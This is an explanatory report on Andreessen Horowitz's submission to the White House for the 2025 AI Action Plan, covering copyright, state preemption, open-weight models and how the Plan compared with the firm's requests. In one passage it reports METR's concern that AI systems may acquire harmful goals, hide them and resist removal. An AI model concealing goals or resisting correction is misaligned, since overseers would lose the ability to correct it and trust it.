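# Andreessen Horowitz's submission and reaction to the 2025 US AI Action Plan

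## The firm and the White House's request for comments, to early 2025

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is a Silicon Valley venture capital firm that invests in technology startups, many of them in artificial intelligence (AI). In March 2025 it sent recommendations for a national AI plan (the submission) to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Three of the firm's officers signed a public summary: Jai Ramaswamy, its chief legal and policy officer, Collin McCune, its head of government affairs, and Matt Perault, its head of AI policy. The firm wanted federal leadership in regulating AI models, support for open-source models and a clarification that copyright law protects training (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault 2025, *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*). The White House published "America's AI Action Plan" (the Plan) on 23 July 2025. It is hard to judge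 whether the firm influenced the Plan without knowing what the firm had at stake and how long it had been making the same case.

### What a16z stands to gain

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded the firm in 2009. According to the cryptocurrency news site ChainCatcher, they started with a $300 million fund, and the firm managed more than $90 billion after raising $15 billion in January 2026. The firm's website listed 1,076 portfolio companies in November 2025, according to Wikipedia's article on the firm.

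A venture capital firm uses outside investors' money to buy shares in young companies, and profits if those companies later go public or are sold to a bigger company. Most of them fail, so the returns depend on a few that grow very large. Anything that raises the cost of building an AI product, such as licence fees or compliance lawyers, therefore lowers the value of what a16z owns. The firm prefers to describe its interest as long-term, and its *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* points out that its funds run for ten to twenty years, which gives the firm a reason to want markets that last.

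In *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness*, a December 2025 filing to the federal government, a16z disclosed that its funds own stakes in numerous AI developers and called itself "a leading investor in startups and open-source AI developers".

An AI model consists mostly of numerical parameters, called weights, which the developer sets by training. Developers of closed models keep the weights to themselves and sell access over the internet. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and adapt it. Both a16z and the Plan often call such models open source, although stricter definitions of that term also require the code and information about the training data. Open-weight models spare startups the cost of training their own. The firm can gain both from companies that release these models and from companies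 that build on them. Its public argument is about competition. In *AI for Startups*, a statement that Microsoft co-signed in November 2024, a16z credited open-source models with narrowing the gap in power between major institutions and "scrappy upstarts".

The firm also invests in large companies, although its rhetoric focuses on small ones. Elon Musk's AI company xAI listed a16z among the investors when it raised $6 billion in May 2024.

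### The copyright comments of 2023

The firm had taken its position on training data seventeen months before it wrote to OSTP. In August 2023 the US Copyright Office asked the public how copyright law should treat AI, and a16z (2023) argued in its 30 October response that training a model on copyrighted works is fair use.

Fair use is the US doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The Copyright Act lists four factors for courts to weigh: the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the copied work; how much of the work was copied; and the effect on the work's market or value. Judges apply them case by case, and no single factor is decisive. A company that copies in a new way cannot be certain it acted lawfully until a court rules that it did.

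The firm began by describing the technology rather than taking the four factors in turn. It said that developers train language models on something close to everything ever written, much of which is under copyright. It argued that training extracts facts and statistical patterns, which copyright does not protect, and is not meant to store the works. It also argued that the output seldom resembles any one work closely enough to infringe, citing research by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, which it read as showing memorisation rates of roughly 1% for models trained on deduplicated data. The firm then cited cases in which courts had excused wholesale copying by an image search engine, by Google's book search and by the maker of a video game emulator, because each copier had put the works to a different and useful purpose.

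The analogy is reasonable but incomplete. Google's book search showed readers short snippets and could lead them to buy the book, whereas a model trained on news stories or novels can produce text that competes with them. This difference bears on the fourth fair use factor, market harm, about which the firm said little directly beyond its assurance that training exploits nobody's protected expression.

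The firm also argued that investors had put "billions and billions of dollars" into AI over a decade or more on the understanding that copyright law allows the copying that training requires. Upsetting that expectation, it wrote, would endanger future investment and might cause the United States to lose its lead over China. Investors' reliance is not one of the four fair use factors, and a judge could reasonably give it little weight. The argument works better as an appeal to policymakers, and it openly acknowledges that a16z and its peers had a financial stake in the answer.

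The firm then argued against the obvious compromise of paying rights owners. It acknowledged that some large owners were willing to sell licences, but said such deals would cover only a small part of what a model needs. Much of the rest consists of blog posts, social media threads and customer reviews whose owners no developer could trace. The firm thought a collective licence created by Congress would fare no better, because the Copyright Office already had trouble matching royalties to owners under a music licensing law that covers roughly 25 million works, and AI developers use billions. Any payment above a negligible sum per work, it said, would come to tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The firm thus recast a dispute between authors and AI companies as one between small companies and big ones, arguing that only the largest technology companies could afford such payments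 and that the startups in which a16z invests would drop out.

### The Little Tech Agenda

The founders named that argument the following summer in *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024). They defined Little Tech as technology startups, in contrast to the "Big Tech" incumbents, and called bad government policy the greatest threat to it. They argued that this happens through regulatory capture, in which a company grows dominant and then lobbies for rules that it can afford to follow but that keep newcomers out. Startups lose these fights, they wrote, partly because they lack the presence in Washington that big companies have. The firm would represent them there, backing politicians who supported Little Tech and opposing those who did not, whatever their party.

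Little of the document is about AI. Andreessen and Horowitz complained that regulators had used investigations, prosecutions and threats against blockchain companies and were getting permission to do the same to AI. They objected at least as strongly to a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains, which they thought would kill both startups and the venture capital industry, and to regulators who stopped big companies from buying startups. Their proposals included more high-skilled immigration, nuclear power and a military supplied by new companies. Copyright, state AI laws and open-source models do not appear. The agenda gave a16z a way of talking about policy, but the firm's specific AI requests came from elsewhere.

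Tech Policy Press' *The Little Tech Agenda Is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* asks why decades of low productivity growth became a problem only once venture capitalists began to worry about their portfolios, and mocks the idea that a startup's sale to Google or Facebook is a victory for Little Tech. The second point is more damaging, because a firm that wants both to challenge the incumbents and to sell companies to them has interests that do not always align with competition. The charge of self-interest proves less, since a rule that benefits a16z can still be a good rule. The agenda provides no data to support its claim that compliance costs fall hardest on startups.

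Within two weeks the founders were backing Donald Trump in the presidential election. Fortune (2024) reported that their main arguments against the Biden administration concerned taxes, AI and crypto, and that its tax proposal was "the final straw" for Andreessen. The magazine also reproduced a post by the investor David Sacks welcoming both men in a list of fellow Trump supporters. Sacks later became Trump's adviser on AI and crypto.

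### Federal law, state law and the two routes between them

By early 2025 the firm had a position on state regulation too. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, an open-weight model that rivalled leading American ones, and state legislatures were in session. On 4 February, Perault (2025) proposed a division of labour between Congress and the states in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*. Congress would legislate on the design, development and performance of models, and on liability for content and intellectual property. States would continue to enforce their consumer protection, civil rights, antitrust and criminal laws against people who misuse AI. He argued that a startup without a lawyer cannot cope with fifty sets of rules, whereas a large platform with hundreds of lawyers can. He also mentioned, with some sympathy, a temporary moratorium on state AI regulation,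 which a bipartisan House task force had discussed.

The Constitution offers two ways to limit state laws. The direct one is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same matter. It rests on the Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". *Preemption*, from the National Association of Attorneys General, describes two forms. Preemption is express when Congress writes into a statute that state laws on a topic must give way. It is implied when a court finds that nobody could obey both laws at once, or that the state law interferes with the purpose of the federal one. Both forms require a federal law, and in early 2025 Congress had passed no general statute on AI models, so state AI laws had little to conflict with.

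The other route needs no act of Congress. Because the Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, courts have long inferred that states may not interfere with that commerce too much, even where Congress has done nothing. Lawyers call this implied limit the dormant Commerce Clause. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *The Evidence Gap*, divide it into three principles:

- A state may not favour its own businesses over those of other states.
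- A state may not regulate conduct that takes place outside its borders.
- A state may not impose a burden on interstate commerce that is clearly excessive in relation to the local benefits.

Discrimination is the surest ground for striking down a law, but Ramaswamy and Perault, both a16z officers, accept that states rarely write AI laws that treat outsiders worse. The reach of the rule against states regulating beyond their borders is unsettled. The remaining ground is Pike balancing, which weighs a law's burdens against its benefits and is named after *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a 1970 Supreme Court case. Ramaswamy and Perault acknowledge that this test is vague. They observe that a law costing $2 for every $1 of benefit might survive, and that nobody knows whether one costing $3 would. Judges seldom have figures for either the burdens or the benefits.

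The Supreme Court narrowed this route further in 2023, when it upheld California's Proposition 12, which bans the sale of pork from pigs raised in very tight confinement, even though the burden fell mostly on farmers in other states. Five justices agreed on the result but not on the method, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law*. Three of them, Neil Gorsuch, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett, thought that courts should not do this kind of balancing at all, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss's *Supreme Court Holds That California Pork Regulations Do Not Violate the Dormant Commerce Clause*. Even a successful challenge removes only the law in question, while a federal statute could preempt every state law in the field.

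The executive branch can give its view in such a lawsuit without being a party to it. The Justice Department does this by filing a brief called a statement of interest, which a judge may find persuasive but is free to disregard. The department can also file one in other kinds of cases, including a copyright suit over AI training.

### The request for comments

President Trump signed Executive Order 14179 on 23 January 2025, three days after he revoked President Biden's main order on AI. The new order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave three officials 180 days, until 22 July, to send the president an action plan for American "dominance" in AI. They were the president's science adviser, the national security adviser and Sacks, the special adviser for AI and crypto.

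OSTP asked for the public's ideas on 6 February. The National Science Foundation published the terms on its behalf in the *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025). Anyone could respond until 15 March, once per person or institution and in no more than 15 pages. The roughly twenty suggested topics included open-source development and intellectual property but not state AI laws, though respondents could raise those under "regulation and governance". The administration already favored lighter regulation. In the notice, it blamed Biden's order for hampering innovation with burdensome requirements and gave avoiding such requirements as one purpose of the new plan.

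On 21 March the law firm Mintz reported a first count of 8,755 comments in *Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments for AI Action Plan* (2025). When OSTP published the comments in late April, the White House put the number at over 10,000. The official archive, *Comments Received in Response to* the request, holds 10,068. NITRD, the federal office that collected the comments for OSTP, reached that figure after removing duplicates and irrelevant messages, so the March count cannot have been complete.

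These numbers combine comments from companies and organized groups with comments from individuals. PYMNTS's *AI Regulations* names Google, OpenAI, a16z and a group of 400 entertainers among the respondents. The archive also includes *Comment on FR Doc # 2025-02305* (2025), a web form in which an anonymous member of the public objects to any new copyright loophole for AI companies. Nobody has to weigh the two kinds equally, and the totals are weak evidence of which comments the drafters read closely.

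The request for information did not legally oblige OSTP to answer the comments it received, so a respondent whom the drafters ignored would have no grounds to sue. OSTP undertook only to take the comments "into consideration", and under the notice no response could form a binding contract with the government. When a federal agency makes a binding regulation, by contrast, it must normally answer the significant comments it receives, and a court can set the regulation aside if it does not.

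A comment can put an argument, or a usable sentence, in front of the people who write the policy. Lynne Parker, then OSTP's principal deputy director, said in the White House's *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) that the administration looked forward to "incorporating the public's comments and innovative ideas". NITRD (2025) announced that the government would also consider the comments when it updated its strategic plan for AI research. After the Plan came out, Dean Ball, one of its drafters at OSTP, thanked the thousands who had written in, in Hyperdimensional's *America’s AI Action Plan*. He thanked them as a group, which doesn't show whose comments influenced the Plan. That influence is even harder to trace because every respondent had to agree that the government could reuse its text "without attribution".

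## What the firm asked for in March 2025

a16z published a summary of its submission on 14 March 2025, the day before the deadline. In it, Ramaswamy and colleagues grouped the firm's requests under three headings: federal leadership in regulating a national market for AI models, regulation of harmful uses instead of model development, and public investment in infrastructure and talent. They dealt with copyright in two sentences and open-source models in one. PYMNTS quoted the full filing on copyright, where the firm asked for a good deal more. The summary may omit specific requests on the other subjects too, though Perault's posts from the same months fill in much of the reasoning.

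### A national market for AI models

The firm wanted the federal government to lead in regulating AI models because the market for them is national and affects commerce, security and foreign relations. States would police harmful conduct within their borders. a16z evidently wanted preemption, though the summary does not use the word. POLITICO's *How should states regulate AI?*, a podcast episode with Perault, presents the firm as wanting the federal government to preempt states on AI development. TechTarget reported that Google asked more bluntly for a federal framework to "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules".

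California has laws on both sides of the line the firm drew. For the states' side, Perault pointed to a legal advisory from California's attorney general, which explained that the state's existing laws on unfair business practices and civil rights can protect consumers from misuse of AI tools. A business that turns customers away because of their race breaks civil rights law whether a clerk or a model makes the decision. AB 2013, enacted in September 2024, falls on the federal side. It requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train a generative AI system, whether or not the system has harmed anyone.

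Other laws are harder to classify, such as Colorado's 2024 AI act. It targets discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending, a traditional state concern, but it places duties on the companies that develop these systems as well as those that use them. The firm's formula does not settle whether states or the federal government should have final authority over such a law.

Perault argued for a single national rule because he thought divergent laws in even a handful of states could slow model development. He wrote that Texas and California did not set American policy in the space race, and that a messaging company would struggle to offer one product in Florida and another in California. He cited as precedent the federal communications law of the 1930s, which Congress updated in 1996, and credited it with creating a national market for American technology companies.

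That precedent also supports the other side. The 1934 law created a federal regulator with extensive powers over the industry and left telephone service within a state largely to that state. In March 2025 Congress had no comparable rules for AI models ready to replace the states' rules. If federal law merely barred the states from acting, developers would face no rules specific to AI models until Congress passed some, which could take years. The firm did call on Congress to legislate, but such a bar would free its portfolio companies from state regulation of their models whether or not Congress ever passed its own rules.

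Perault also praised the states as laboratories of policy. His example was the regulatory sandbox, in which a state lets companies test a product for a short time under modified rules. Under his division of labour, a state could try lighter rules for companies but not stricter ones for models.

### Regulating use instead of development

The firm asked the government to regulate harms and leave model development alone, a shorter version of the argument Perault (2025) made in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, published on 27 January. He wrote that no single law regulates how companies build computers, but a person who uses one to commit a crime is liable for it, as is someone who attacks another person with a hammer. He drew a closer parallel with the internet, where lawmakers placed no burdens on the protocols that move data between computers or carry web pages and email, but held developers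 and users accountable when they broke the law.

The computer analogy is weaker than it looks. Federal rules limit the radio interference a computer may give off. Governments also set safety standards for car design and require manufacturers to test medicines before selling them. They do this where the damage from a bad product would be too severe, or too hard to trace, to leave to the courts afterwards. The analogy holds only if an AI model is more like a hammer than a medicine, which is the real point of disagreement.

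Some of the risks that other respondents described look more like the medicine case. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, told OSTP that within a few years the most advanced models would probably be able to design devastating cyberattacks or synthesise deadly pathogens. Preventing a pandemic is far better than prosecuting a terrorist after it has begun. The group wanted any lab that builds state-of-the-art models and receives government contracts to demonstrate robust safeguards against weapons of mass destruction.

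METR's *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025) raises a different problem. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thought it plausible that AI systems will end up with harmful goals, conceal them and resist attempts to remove them. There might then be no human wrongdoer to punish. METR asked for narrow formal standards on how and when developers should measure their models. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group, wanted federal agencies to help shape how private companies both develop and use AI, and cited guidance from Trump's first term in support.

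Enforcement after the fact is especially hard with open-weight models. A company that discovers a danger in a closed model can withdraw or correct it, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. In its summary, the firm asks for government support for open-weight models but doesn't explain how enforcement would deal with this problem.

Ramaswamy and colleagues dismissed rules on development as a product of "speculative fear", and in March 2025 the catastrophic risks were mostly forecasts. Perault left room for new laws if they addressed risks backed by evidence and did more good than harm. That standard works for harms that start small, but it works badly when the first evidence of a risk would be a disaster. The firm later softened its position. The nine pillars of a16z's federal roadmap include protection against catastrophic cyber and national security risks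 and a national standard for model transparency.

The claim that existing law already covers AI misuse is largely right. *AI Action Plan Should Uphold Free Speech, Promote Open Source Models*, from the technology think tank TechFreedom, makes much the same argument. Laws against fraud, discrimination and deceptive trade have no exception for AI. But they mainly reach the person who misuses a model, and it is less clear when the developer should be liable. In February, Perault proposed that Congress define liability for AI content as it had done for the internet. The best-known internet statute of that kind, Section 230, shields websites from most claims over what their users post. A similar shield for AI developers would reduce the protection existing law gives victims.

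The firm's familiar point that compliance costs take a larger share of a small company's budget is plausible, because much legal work costs about the same for a company of ten people as for one of ten thousand. Lawmakers can respond by exempting small developers. California's SB 1047, a safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which a startup with no lawyer on staff would not be building.

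The firm blurred this distinction by using the word "startup" broadly. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote that all the recent cutting-edge AI products had come from startups, not Big Tech. The claim leaves out Google's models and makes sense only if OpenAI and Anthropic count as startups. Both had raised billions of dollars and could afford many lawyers.

Exemptions have drawbacks. Newsom objected that a threshold based on size and cost could miss smaller, specialised models that are just as dangerous. Startups could also suffer indirectly if a large developer decided releasing an open-weight model was no longer worth the legal risk. These are good reasons to design a threshold carefully, but they do not show that every rule on development hurts small companies.

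### Copyright

In the summary, the firm urged the administration to clarify that existing copyright law protects developers' ability to train models. In the full filing, according to PYMNTS, a16z called access to training data "now the most important factor in determining global AI leadership" and accused "legacy media companies" of waging war on its use. It argued that an aggressive reading of copyright law would put American developers at a disadvantage against rivals in countries with looser rules, such as China. It also wanted the Justice Department to file statements of interest in pending lawsuits saying that current law permits training on copyrighted works.

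The firm had argued for fair use at length in 2023. In 2025, it added a request that the government side with developers in court. This was one of the easiest requests to grant because the executive branch could do it without Congress.

The firm proposed that the department argue in court that training is transformative, uses no more data than necessary, and poses no risk to the market for the original work. These arguments correspond to purpose, amount and market effect, three of the four fair use factors.

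A use is transformative if it gives the copied work a new purpose or character. There is a good case that training does this, since a developer copies a novel to extract patterns of language, not to offer the novel to readers. But in February 2025 a federal judge in Delaware rejected fair use in an AI case against Ross Intelligence, which had used material from Thomson Reuters's legal research service to build a competing one. Publishers cited the ruling to OSTP in the News/Media Alliance's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025). The ruling's reach is limited because Ross's product was a legal search tool and the judge noted that the case did not involve generative AI.

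The claim about quantity is difficult to test. Developers usually copy whole works, as the copiers did in the cases the firm cited in 2023. But more good data nearly always improves a model, so it is hard to imagine an amount that would exceed what training needs, and a limit that no developer could break does little to help a judge decide a case.

The claim that training poses no market risk is the easiest of the three to dispute. The News/Media Alliance, which represents over 2,200 publishers, pointed to more than 100 publicly reported licensing deals between AI developers and owners of text, film, photographs and music. It added that courts had already recognised such licensing markets. If some developers pay for training data, an owner whose work another developer takes for free may have lost a sale. Developers can reply that an owner loses a fee only if the law entitles the owner to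 one, so counting the fee as harm assumes that the law requires a licence. That reply is reasonable, but it does not address cases where a model's output competes with the works used to train it.

The alliance did not name a16z, but it disputed the firm's account of who gains if training data is free. It argued that smaller AI companies were often the ones exploring licences, some by sharing revenue with publishers, and it named ProRata and Bria AI among the companies with deals. It said Big Tech could tie its AI products to its search engines and so obtain data on a scale that startups could not match. The examples show that some startups can pay for some data, but they do not refute the firm's 2023 argument that nobody could license everything a general-purpose language model needs.

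The alliance and a16z agreed that copyright law needed no revision. The alliance was content with the law because judges could apply fair use case by case. It wanted the government to leave the disputes to them and to encourage licensing and more disclosure of what developers copy. a16z wanted the government to declare how fair use applied before the courts had ruled. Sag (2025), a law professor at Emory University, took a position between these in *Copyright and the AI Action Plan*. He thought precedent favoured the developers and wanted the Plan to affirm the importance of fair use, but he also urged the government to be ready to act if the courts ruled against them.

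More than 400 people in the entertainment industry, including Cate Blanchett and Paul McCartney, signed an open letter against weakening copyright, in response to OpenAI and Google rather than a16z. The letter, as quoted by the Columbia Journalism Review, accused AI companies of seeking a "special government exemption" and told them to negotiate licences like every other industry. The accusation does not quite fit a16z, which asked for a declaration about existing law rather than a new exception, though the result could be the same for a novelist whose book a developer has copied. The signatories also warned, according to PYMNTS, that 2.3 million jobs and $229 billion in annual wages were under threat. Those totals seem to cover the whole arts and entertainment industry, not just the losses that unlicensed training would cause.

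IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) used AI to analyse the whole archive of responses, and found that about 95% of the 9,313 from individuals related to AI and copyright. It judged over 90% of the individuals' comments to be negative, extremely short and without substance. These comments are good evidence that the firm's copyright request was unpopular with the people who wrote in, but they gave the plan's drafters few legal arguments to consider.

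### Open-source models

Ramaswamy and colleagues called it "vital" that the United States continue to support open-source models, which they said reduce barriers to entry and provide transparency. They did not specify a programme, purchase or rule. This is surprisingly little for a firm that has invested heavily in open-source developers. The firm may have mainly wanted the government not to restrict these models, in which case its request to leave model development unregulated already covered most of what it needed.

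Other respondents were more specific. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI, for example, asked the administration to prioritise government use of open-source models. By December 2025 a16z was more specific too, requesting federal funding for research that uses and improves open-source models, and a requirement that federally funded researchers release non-sensitive data for AI training under permissive licences. It also wanted investment in standards that let different AI systems work together, so customers would not be stuck with one company's platform.

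Open source was a minor subject in the responses as a whole. IFP counted 156 recommendations on it out of 4,784, or about 3%. Some respondents wanted the government to fund open models or give their developers computing power, while others wanted it to evaluate the risks and define responsible release practices. The firm did not mention risk in its sentence on open source.

### The institute and the workforce

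The firm was more concrete about public investment. It wanted the government to establish a National AI Competitiveness Institute that would give startups and researchers computing power, data and evaluation tools. Three days after the summary appeared, *A Policy Blueprint for US Investment in AI Talent and Infrastructure* (Perault, 2025) proposed placing the institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The institute would provide cloud computing and help young companies find affordable evaluations of their models. It could also open up data from federally funded research, which funding recipients would have to publish in standard formats suited to AI training.

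Besides the institute, Perault suggested regional computing hubs, vouchers that startups could spend on commercial cloud services, and tax benefits for cloud companies that support startups. He also wanted the government to buy more from new companies. He complained that under existing procurement rules, a startup often cannot win a contract without experience that it can only get from a contract.

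Ramaswamy and colleagues cited the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois as a precedent for the institute, crediting it with the first web browser. They meant Mosaic, which Marc Andreessen helped write there as a student. Mosaic was the first browser to become widely popular, though others existed before it. It is still a fair example of a valuable product from a publicly funded computing centre.

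It is less clear why the country needed a new institute, since the firm did not explain in its summary what one would do better than the National AI Research Resource. The National Science Foundation had been running a pilot of this resource, which gives researchers access to computing power and data, since January 2024. IFP found that many respondents wanted the government to fund it properly and open it to startups as well as academics.

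The institute would also be too small to put startups on equal terms with the leading developers. In its December filing, a16z proposed a cluster of about 10,000 advanced GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. xAI, one of the firm's own investments, had built a cluster of 100,000 in 2024. The institute could still support academic research and small or specialised models. But taxpayers would bear costs that venture capital firms and their portfolio companies would otherwise pay. The case for the institute is therefore stronger for university researchers than for startups with wealthy backers.

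For workers, the firm proposed AI literacy courses and training programmes. Perault also proposed reforming the National Apprenticeship Act, noting that 94% of people who complete an apprenticeship find employment, though that figure excludes those who drop out. The most unusual proposal was a partnership to train Americans as AI labellers, who tag data or rate a model's answers for use in training. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote that the Chinese government already supported such jobs and that Chinese AI companies benefited. But labelling is often poorly paid, and developers increasingly use AI models to do it, so demand for these workers could disappear after they have trained.

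## What the July 2025 plan contained and how the firm responded

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws as part of a tax and spending bill. Senators made it a condition of federal broadband funding, then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it from the bill.

McCune explained the defeat in a16z's *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, a podcast from that September. He said that people wrongly believed the moratorium would block every state law for ten years, a policy the firm might not have fully supported. The bill also depended on Republican votes alone, so one or two senators could defeat the provision. He mainly blamed poor organisation by the supporters of preemption. A 99 to 1 vote suggests a bigger problem than thin margins, although senators often abandon a provision together once a deal on it collapses.

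The defeat left the Plan's drafters without a new statute to override state law. A president cannot do that with a policy document, so the drafters had to work with laws Congress had already passed.

### The requests and the text

The White House published the Plan three weeks later. According to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*, it is 28 pages long and has more than 90 actions under three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, signed the introduction with Sacks and Marco Rubio, the acting national security adviser.

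The Plan is not itself binding. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out that three executive orders Trump signed the same day do bind federal agencies. The orders concern ideological bias in the models the government buys, permits for data centres, and AI exports. None deals with state AI laws or copyright.

The table compares the Plan's text with the requests in the firm's summary. It also includes the court filings that a16z requested in its full submission and Perault's March proposal on research data.

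| What a16z asked for | What the Plan contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Federal leadership in regulating AI models | Limits on funding for states with burdensome AI rules; a Federal Communications Commission review; no preemption | Pursued by other means |
| Regulation of harmful use, not development | Reviews of federal rules and past enforcement cases; no general principle | Pursued by other means |
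| A statement that copyright law protects training | Nothing | Absent |
| Statements of interest in copyright lawsuits | Nothing | Absent |
| Support for open-source models | A dedicated section that leaves release to the developer | Adopted |
| A National AI Competitiveness Institute | Growth of an existing research programme; a financial market for computing power | Pursued by other means |
| Publication of data from federally funded research | A disclosure requirement for some datasets | Adopted |
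| AI literacy and training programmes | Several actions on skills and retraining | Adopted |
| Support for AI labelling jobs | Nothing | Absent |

### State law and federal enforcement

The Plan has two measures aimed at the states. The White House budget office would work with agencies that have discretionary AI-related funding, so that they consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding if the state's rules might make the money less effective. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would evaluate whether state AI rules interfere with its duties under the Communications Act of 1934.

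In *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, Andrews called this another attempt to stop states from regulating AI. It is much weaker than the moratorium because a state that loses a grant keeps its law, and startups there must still obey it. An agency can generally attach to a grant only the conditions that the grant's statute allows, which is presumably why the drafters added "consistent with applicable law". The FCC regulates communications by wire and radio, and its authority probably does not extend to the design of an AI model.

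Perault had cited the same 1934 act in February as a precedent for a national market. That is weak evidence that the plan borrowed from him, since the act created the FCC and any role for the agency would have to be based on it.

The Plan also says states should stay free to pass "prudent laws" that do not hold back innovation too much, but it does not define a prudent law or a burdensome one. The firm distinguished laws on model development from laws on harmful conduct, regardless of how strict they were. Under the Plan's wording, a state could pass a mild law on development and keep its funding, while a strict law on harmful use might cost it money. Perault glossed over this difference in September, when he said the Plan had material that would help secure the federal and state roles as the firm saw them.

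The firm got much of what it wanted on federal regulation. The plan included no licences or compulsory safety tests for developers, and it proposed asking businesses and the public which federal rules hinder AI. It also ordered a review of Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigations begun under Biden, to ensure none relied on theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation". The review is awkward for the firm's argument because a16z had offered enforcement of existing consumer protection law as the alternative to rules on models, and the FTC is the main federal agency that enforces that law.

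One measure conflicts with the firm's formula because it would set a condition on how companies build their models. Developers would have to keep their large language models objective and free of "top-down ideological bias", but only if they want to sell them to the federal government.

### Open models, computing power and training

America's AI Action Plan gave open models their own section. It argued that startups can use them without depending on a closed provider, that businesses and governments can run them on data too sensitive to send to a vendor, and that academics need access to weights for rigorous experiments. It also saw "geostrategic value" in American models becoming a global standard. It described the decision of whether and how to release a model as "fundamentally up to the developer". That statement may matter more to Andreessen Horowitz, which has stakes in open-source developers,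 than the actions listed after it.

Only one of those five actions deals specifically with open models. Under it, a Commerce Department agency would convene interested parties to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt them. The rest concern computing power and research planning. The AI Alliance had also asked the administration to avoid export controls on open models. The Plan does not name such a control, but one action promotes joint controls with allies on the "AI tech stack", and elsewhere the Plan includes models in that stack.

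The plan took a quite different approach to computing power from a16z, which had proposed an institute. It noted that companies that need a lot of computing must often sign long-term contracts with one of the largest cloud providers, which many startups cannot afford. It proposed helping to create spot and forward markets for computing, like those for commodities. A startup could buy computing for immediate use at the current price in a spot market, or agree now on a price for later use in a forward market. These markets would spare startups long commitments but would not give them computing power or the money to buy it.

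For academics, the Plan called for expanding the National AI Research Resource pilot and making it a permanent operation that would connect "researchers and educators" to computing, models and data. Perault said in September that the Plan included the idea of a central federal resource to lower startups' costs. That is a generous reading, because the action on the permanent resource does not mention startups.

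The Plan more closely matches the request about research data. Perault had called for an "AI-Ready Data Initiative" for federally funded research. The Plan would require federally funded researchers to disclose non-proprietary, non-sensitive datasets that AI models use during their research. A government committee would also recommend minimum quality standards for scientific data used to train AI models.

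The Plan's proposals on workforce training were more detailed than those in the firm's summary. The Treasury would clarify that employers can often pay for AI courses tax-free, and the Labor Department would fund rapid retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI. A new research hub would study AI's effects on employment. The Plan would also expand apprenticeships, mainly for electricians and others who build and maintain AI infrastructure, not for the labellers a16z had wanted to train.

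### Copyright

The Plan never uses the terms "copyright" or "fair use." It mentions intellectual property only as something that belongs to American AI companies and needs protection from security risks.

In his speech at the Plan's launch, Trump addressed copyright, saying that nobody could expect AI developers to pay for every article or book from which a model learns. He also called for a single federal standard in place of fifty state ones. On both points he went further than the Plan and came closer to what a16z wanted, but his remarks did not change the law or instruct any agency to act.

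The drafters may have preferred to leave copyright to the courts, as publishers had urged. In June two federal judges in California, ruling on the facts before them, had accepted fair use defences for AI training, which made a government declaration less urgent for developers.

### What the Plan added

Most of the Plan's actions concern matters that Ramaswamy and colleagues did not raise in their summary. They used "infrastructure" to mean shared resources such as computing power. In the Plan, the word mostly refers to power plants, chip factories and data centres. The Plan proposed faster environmental permits and the use of federal land to build them.

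The plan also called for tighter export controls. The government would explore ways to verify the location of advanced AI chips and would introduce new controls on components of chipmaking equipment. McCune said in September that the firm had spent most of its time on model regulation, not export controls.

The AI Action Plan differs most from the firm's summary on risk. It warned that leading models could soon create "novel national security risks", including help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would evaluate frontier models for these risks in partnership with their developers. A Pentagon research agency would lead work on understanding and controlling AI systems, and institutions with federal research funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders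 and customers. These measures place few direct duties on AI developers, so a16z could accept them. But under the plan, risks that the firm had called "speculative fear" are a present concern for government.

### The firm's response

The day after the launch, the White House collected praise from about fifty companies and organisations in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025). It includes statements from the venture capital firm Lightspeed, the policy institute of another such firm, General Catalyst, and xAI, in which a16z has invested, but none from a16z itself. The closest is a statement from the American Innovators Network, an a16z-backed lobbying group that says it represents "Little Tech companies". The group commended the president for policies that "empower innovation" but did not discuss any particular measure.

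On 15 August, Martin Casado and Anjney Midha, general partners at the firm, discussed the Plan at length in *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025), an episode hosted by Erik Torenberg. The episode presented the Plan as the result of a dramatic shift from "pause AI" to "win the AI race". According to its description, the Plan puts scientific progress and open source "at the center". This overstates the role of open source, which is the subject of one of the Plan's thirty sections. In the video version, a16z's *The Current Reality of American AI Policy* (2025), one speaker argued that the United States had spent forty years learning how to balance competing interests in technology policy, and would need "a pretty damn good reason" to depart from that approach.

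According to getAbstract, a company that summarises books and podcasts, the partners welcomed the Plan's focus on evaluating AI and apparently had one complaint, that it did too little to involve universities. The summary misidentifies the host, so its details need some caution. The complaint is reasonable because, although the Plan gives the National Science Foundation a part in many actions, the administration had proposed that spring to cut the foundation's budget by more than half.

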